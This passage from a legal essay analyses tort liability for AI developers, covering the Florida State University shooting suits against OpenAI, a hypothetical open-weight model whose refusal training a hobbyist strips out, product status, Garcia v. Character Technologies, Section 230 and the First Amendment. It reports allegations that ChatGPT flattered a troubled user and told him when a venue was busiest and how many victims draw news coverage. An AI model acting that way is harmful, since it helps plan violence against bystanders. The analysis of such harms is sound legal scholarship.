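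The same person can be the third party in one suit and the victim in another. Suzanne Adams's son killed her, and both their estates are suing OpenAI. The son's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to murder and suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case proceed alongside the mother's state case because it was doubtful that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Neither estate benefits from clearing OpenAI, but they have opposite interests in how much blame falls on the son.

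### The Florida State University suits

The clearest test of these rules is a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded several other people. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in the shooting. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*.

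She alleges that the accused gunman, a student at the university, had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. He described loneliness, depression and bullying, asked repeatedly about suicide and discussed earlier school shootings, including one at his own university. ChatGPT allegedly flattered him, identified guns in photographs he uploaded, explained how they worked, and told him when the student union was busiest and how many victims would usually attract national news coverage. She says that on the day of the attack he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and that ChatGPT answered without referring the conversation to a human reviewer.

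Other victims later sued. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that Reese Gourley, a student whom the gunman shot, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, seeking punitive damages as well as compensation. Madison Askins's and Elizabeth Mall's complaints, both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

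The first dispute is over factual causation. The widow alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm," CyberScoop reports. OpenAI responds that the information was widely available online, according to Martin (2026) in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. That is a strong response on the student union's busy hours, which anyone could look up or observe. It does not answer the allegation that months of flattery and validation turned a troubled student toward violence, though proving that will require psychological evidence about a man who may have had other reasons to attack. The missing referral raises the separate question of whether a reviewer would have acted in time. A referral on the last day would have left hours at most, so the plaintiffs would do better to cite earlier conversations.

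In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit by a woman, apparently Chabba's widow. According to Law360, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT is a product. The widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

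OpenAI's point about foreseeability has some force, because an attack looks more obvious in hindsight than it did among millions of ordinary conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would produce 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Sending every alert to the police would be useless and a serious intrusion on privacy. But a company can take steps short of calling the police, such as refusing to answer questions about targets or having staff read the worst cases. The plaintiffs have a much stronger argument for those measures than for a general duty to report.

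Florida courts recognize a duty of care when conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk," and they normally leave proximate cause to the jury. These rules favor the plaintiffs if the judge accepts that ChatGPT increased the danger. OpenAI will prefer to describe the case as a failure to control a stranger, which carries a much narrower duty.

If the plaintiffs win, the division of fault could be very expensive for OpenAI. A jury would naturally put most of the blame on the gunman, who probably cannot pay. But in 1997, the Florida Supreme Court held that a careless defendant cannot reduce its share of liability by blaming the intentional criminal it should have guarded against. That case concerned a man shot by an unknown attacker in a Wal-Mart parking lot. The legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but the older rule may still apply to other defendants.

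As of early December 2026, the federal court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motions. Florida's own suit accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Aiding and abetting usually requires knowing and substantial help, which is more than carelessness. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court applied such a standard under a federal antiterrorism statute and rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters use the service. A federal judge has since returned Florida's case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so state and federal judges may reach different views of the same shooting.

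### Published weights and missing safeguards

OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT because it runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this ability when other people run the model on theirs. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist retrains it to stop refusing and posts the new version online. A criminal then uses that version to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late.

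The criminal is plainly liable to the patient's family but may be abroad, unidentified or penniless. The hobbyist removed the safeguard on purpose and could easily have foreseen that some people would use the modified model for crime. Not posting it would have been only a small burden. Any defense the hobbyist might offer that security researchers need models that discuss attacks freely would be more convincing if the hobbyist had offered the model only to researchers. The hobbyist is also unlikely to have enough money to compensate the family.

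The family will therefore seek compensation from the developer. The developer did not know the hobbyist or the criminal, but people routinely strip safeguards from open-weight models, so the general risk was foreseeable. Although the developer cannot monitor users, suspend an account or recall copies after publication, it could have tested beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguard, filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data, offered access only through its own servers, or released the model to a small group first.

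Old cases about machinery suggest how courts might treat the modification. In 1980 New York's highest court refused to hold the maker of a plastic-molding machine liable for a worker's injury after his employer had cut a hole in the safety gate, even though the maker knew that customers altered the machine. In 1998 the same court held that the maker of a meat grinder whose guard had been removed could still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using it without one. Courts in many other states ask whether the alteration was foreseeable. Under the 1980 decision, the hobbyist's retraining might end the developer's responsibility for the design, while a foreseeability test would probably allow the claim to proceed. A warning would accomplish little here, because the criminal wants the dangerous version.

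These cases concern products liability. In a negligence case, the court would also weigh the benefits of open release, such as letting scientists inspect a model and hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company. Suppose that publishing the weights, rather than hosting the model, raises the chance of a $2 billion attack by half a percentage point, which adds $10 million in expected harm. If open release brings society $30 million in benefits that hosting would not, publishing is reasonable. But suppose the developer could have halved the added risk by filtering the training data, at a cost of $3 million, including any lost usefulness. Filtering would have prevented $5 million in expected harm, so the developer was careless not to filter, even though it was reasonable to publish.

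Factual causation could still defeat the claim. If five equally capable models without safeguards were already available, the criminal would probably have used one of them instead, so the developer's carelessness would have made no difference. The first company to publish a more dangerous capability is therefore more exposed to liability than those that follow. The family could object that, on this reasoning, two careless developers could each escape liability by pointing to the other.

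No U.S. court appears to have decided whether a developer must pay for harm from an open-weight model that someone else modified. Courts also do not seem to have ruled on whether a developer that publishes weights for free owes the same care as one that sells access, or on how a jury should count benefits to the public at large.

### Two federal proposals on misuse

Congress could settle some of this before the courts do. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models." Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, notes that the framework would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework only makes recommendations to Congress, so it does not bind the Florida court.

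Six months later, the senators behind the bipartisan push for liability took nearly the opposite position. Law360 reports that they wanted both makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, and argued that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Congress could adopt both positions by blocking state claims and creating a federal one in their place. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether the developer or the victim should bear the loss when the criminal cannot pay.

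A 2005 federal gun law offers a model for the White House approach. It bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their weapons. It allows suits for negligent entrustment, but in design-defect cases it treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole proximate cause. A similar rule for AI would probably end the Florida design claims if Congress applied it to pending cases, though the negligent-entrustment claims might survive.

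Applying such a rule to chatbots would be harder than applying it to guns. Tran notes that the system's design and the user's input together produce the output, so a plaintiff can describe the same conversation as a design failure or as a user's crime. Tran expects specific duties to survive a federal ban, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a crisis-prevention protocol. A broader duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards would be easier to attack as disguised liability for what users do, and states might stop writing such laws. The Florida plaintiffs' complaint about the missing human review is close to the boundary between these two kinds of duty.

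## Whether an AI system is a product and its output protected speech

Strict liability for defects covers products but not services or ideas. The burned users in California and Iowa can rely on it only if a court accepts the home-repair assistant as a product. They could then sue every commercial seller in the supply chain without proving that any of them was careless. Section 230 or the First Amendment could defeat both that claim and a negligence claim. If the FingerLakes1 item does describe the report by Smith and colleagues, they regarded product status and the application of both defenses as unresolved in late 2024.

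### What counts as a product

The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way, but services do not. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is intangible and answers each person differently, like a service, but the company supplies the same model to millions of people, like a manufactured product.

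Defendants stress that software is intangible, and their best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 federal appeals court decision. Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court held that the paper and print of a book may be a product but the ideas in it are not. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges thought a chart was a tool and the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a chart. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check what its authors write.

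Under *Winter*, printed boiler instructions would not count as a product, just as the mushroom guide did not. But the court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for. Putnam only published another person's book, whereas the developer and deployer built the system that generated the instructions. That difference should help the users' negligence claim even if they lose on product status.

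Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, rather than whether software is tangible. The main reasons are mass production and the risk of widespread harm. Some courts already reason this way. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons for a small group of customers were not a product, and an Ohio court held the same about a one-of-a-kind swimming pool. A federal appeals court held that navigation charts were products because their publisher mass-produced them without tailoring them to the buyer. By this reasoning, ChatGPT resembles off-the-shelf software, while an agent trained on one law firm's files looks more like a service. The home-repair assistant is closer to ChatGPT, since the deployer customized it once and then offered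 the same version to everyone.

Courts can still disagree about whether customization keeps something from being a product. In the litigation over social media addiction, a California state court held that the platforms were not products because users' experiences differed, despite a common algorithm. A federal court in California examined the features separately and treated several as products, including endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time. A chatbot's answers vary even more than social media feeds do, but a slot machine also gives players different results and is clearly a product.

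### One bad answer under two tests

If the assistant is a product, the users still have to prove that it was defective. The user in California can try the consumer expectations test if the judge accepts that jurors know what to expect of a language model. The companies will reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but that may not persuade a jury that has seen the deployer's advertisements. Adam Raine's family uses this test against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

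The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, usually by considering a safer alternative. Suppose the assistant causes ten burns a year, each with losses of $500,000. A version that consulted the manufacturer's manual before answering would prevent eight of them, saving $4 million a year, and would cost $1 million a year in computing and slower answers. The existing design is defective under this test because the safer version would save four times what it costs.

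Courts developed strict liability mainly for manufacturing defects, as Sharkey explains, such as a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode. It fitted less well when the plaintiff objected to the bottle's design. Most courts now use a reasonableness test for warnings and some version of a risk-utility test for designs, which is almost the same comparison a jury would make when applying the Hand formula to a negligence claim. Product status may therefore change less than the term "strict liability" suggests. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, although the court would not extend products liability to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

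Negligence and defect claims still differ in some ways. A developer that tested carefully but missed the flaw has a good defense to negligence, whereas a defect claim concerns the assistant itself, although the Restatement counts only foreseeable risks. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which helps plaintiffs when only the defendant understands the system. The deployer may also have to pay for a defect in the model that it could not have found. Plaintiffs have little reason to choose between the claims. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads design and warning claims in both strict liability and negligence.

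A more ambitious plaintiff could call the wrong answer a manufacturing defect and would then not have to propose another design. The assistant usually gives the steps in the right order, so this answer departed from what its makers intended. But the comparison with a cracked bottle is weak. The cracked bottle differs physically from the others, while the same model gave both the dangerous answer and the safe ones, so its error rate is better seen as part of the design.

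### Warnings

A well-designed product can still be defective if the seller fails to warn of a risk that is not obvious. The notice under every answer that the assistant can make mistakes does not warn users that a wrong step could fill a basement with gas. The deployer could show a specific warning whenever a user asks about gas, at almost no cost. The users would also have to show that they would have obeyed such a warning. Some states presume that people follow warnings, but the companies could rebut this by pointing out that all three users skipped the leak check their manual required.

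General disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court rejected the claim over ChatGPT's false statements partly because the chatbot's warnings meant that no reasonable person could take the output as fact. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so the ruling is of limited use against someone suing over burns. The Restatement's commentary also rejects warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

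Under the Restatement, the duty to warn can continue after a sale, so a seller that learns of a substantial risk may have to tell existing customers. Sharkey concludes that developers cannot ignore what happens to a model's users after release, even if they tested it beforehand. OpenAI could show every ChatGPT user a new warning within hours, but the publisher of an open-weight model may not know who is running it.

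### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida issued the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters, soon after turning 14 in April 2023. He became attached to one of the characters and later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, Google and others. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed.

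Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the lack of a way to report problems. In a passage quoted by Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Conway reasoned that although the conversations may have caused the harm, the alleged design defects had made them possible. At that stage, the judge also accepted a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app.

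Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thinks the distinction between an app and its ideas makes no sense. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that intangible services should never count as products. The ruling on Google also alarms him, because any developer that lets others build on its model might become strictly liable for their services and stop offering the model. That fear seems somewhat exaggerated. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in an integration that made the finished product defective. A developer that merely licensed a model without defects to the home-repair company would meet neither condition.

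*Garcia* only partly helps the burned users. It supports their claim that software can be a product, but their injury came from the order of a few sentences, which looks like expression. They would have a stronger claim that the assistant did not consult the manual or check answers about gas.

No other court has to follow the decision, because it is a trial judge's early ruling. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. National Law Review reports that the judge also refused to certify an early appeal. The companies settled in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court reviewed the case. They also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

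As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI denies that it is in a motion in the Florida State University suits, which could lead to the next ruling.

### Whether a statute should decide

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2937*), would classify AI systems as products nationwide and give injured people four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous even if the developer was careful (strict liability). To show careless design, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill does not make clear whether a plaintiff who relies on strict liability must also propose an alternative, which could matter more than whether AI systems are classified as products.

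In other respects the bill favors plaintiffs. A jury could infer a design defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one, much as under the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. Developers would not have to warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the injury occurred earlier.

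States could act on their own. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers state legislatures a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also authorize joint and several liability, which lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any one of the companies responsible.

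Sharkey supports products liability mainly because it produces information about risks. Regulators approve a drug on the basis of clinical trials, but some risks appear only once millions of people take it. The threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for those risks, and the lawsuits themselves reveal hidden dangers. AI developers face no comparable review before release, so Sharkey sees lawsuits as both a stopgap and a source of evidence for later regulation. This argument is difficult to reconcile with Ramakrishnan's concern that developers avoid investigating risks because the results could help plaintiffs. Truly strict liability would ease that concern, since ignorance would not excuse a developer, but most design and warning claims still depend on what the developer could have foreseen.

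Dean Ball would give products liability a smaller role. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes the American regime as exceptionally broad and notes that most attempts to pass general liability laws for software developers have failed. Ball proposes private certification of developers instead. This is attractive because a jury sees one badly burned person and one safer design, but not the many people the existing assistant helped.

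Ball's approach makes most sense where a certifier knows more than a jury. It is less convincing for a missing gas warning, which ordinary jurors can easily understand. Sharkey has the better argument about mass-market chatbots, at least on whether they are products, because the developer can test one model and spread the cost of injuries over millions of customers.

### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's own words?

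Even a plaintiff with a good tort claim could lose under Section 230, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider," as quoted in Reason magazine. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Section 230 therefore does not protect an AI company that helped create a dangerous sentence, even if someone else helped too.

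Suppose a member of a plumbing forum posts the boiler steps in the wrong order. If the assistant quotes the post and links to it, the companies have a good case when they compare themselves to a search engine. If the assistant summarizes the post and repeats the mistake, their case is weaker, but the dangerous error still came from the forum member. If the post was correct and the assistant reversed two steps while summarizing it, the error came entirely from the assistant. That matters because federal appeals courts commonly ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

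A newly written answer is even harder to attribute to someone else. The developer could argue that the model learned every phrase from other people's writing and responded to the user's question, but by the same reasoning, the writers a novelist had read would be the providers of the novel. The deployer has a slightly better argument because it can call the developer the other provider, unless the deployer's own instructions helped produce the answer.

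No U.S. court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answers. The closest decisions concern social media companies that use AI for other purposes. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts a 2024 ruling on X with two rulings on Meta. The first found that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, while the other two found that Meta might lose its protection when its tools alter or enhance advertisements. In the more recent Meta case, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* from March 2026, the advertising tools generated content themselves. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter write that such output will count as the platform's own if other courts agree. Techdirt reports that a Munich court, applying German law, treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content in 2026.

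Section 230 has not played a central role in the individual tort suits against AI companies so far, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, which adds that Sam Altman appeared to distance AI companies from that defense in his 2023 Senate testimony. Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's case over Instagram's allegedly addictive features proceed, reasoning that the alleged harm came from Meta's own conduct, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports.

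### Whose speech is it?

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing protected speech, including through damages awarded by a court. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a company invoking this protection must identify a person or corporation whose rights are at stake. One candidate is the developer, which chose the training data and shaped the model's manner, somewhat as an editor shapes a magazine, although nobody at the company wrote, read or intended the particular sentence. The other is the user, because the Constitution also protects a person's right to receive speech.

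In *Garcia*, Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' First Amendment rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. Goldman finds this absurd because speech is words strung together, and he thinks Conway should have asked who the speaker was. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. The critics are probably right on this point, because a reader still has an interest in receiving a political argument when a machine composed it.

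An AI company could still be liable even if a court treats its system's output as speech. Courts award damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation and fraud, but they have usually rejected claims that a book, song or film inspired someone to do harm. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Character Technologies cited a long line of similar cases, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Osbourne was singing to the public, but a chatbot can answer one teenager's messages for months and respond to signs of distress. Courts may find that closer to personal advice, for which therapists and doctors can be liable.

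Suits about design have an advantage because a court can fault an app for lacking age checks or session limits without deciding that any idea is too dangerous to express. But in *Angelilli v. Activision*, a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, reasoning in a passage quoted by Goldman that calling it addictive seemed to be another way of calling it engaging. Goldman also argued in 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. Later that year the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision weakens Goldman's argument but does not settle whether the government can require them for general-purpose chatbots.

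A company that calls an answer its own speech to gain First Amendment protection will find it harder to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided the information. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this reasoning against TikTok, holding that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. A company can avoid saying who the speaker is by relying on users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did.

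The hardest claims concern design features that work only through words. The plaintiffs in California say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people, but they can prove this design claim only by showing what ChatGPT wrote, and the remedy would be a model that writes something else. The same is true of the boiler assistant. One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the proposed fix would keep the model from expressing an opinion or a user from hearing one. Making the assistant consult the boiler's manual would not do either, but making a chatbot less agreeable might do both, depending on what it stopped agreeing with.
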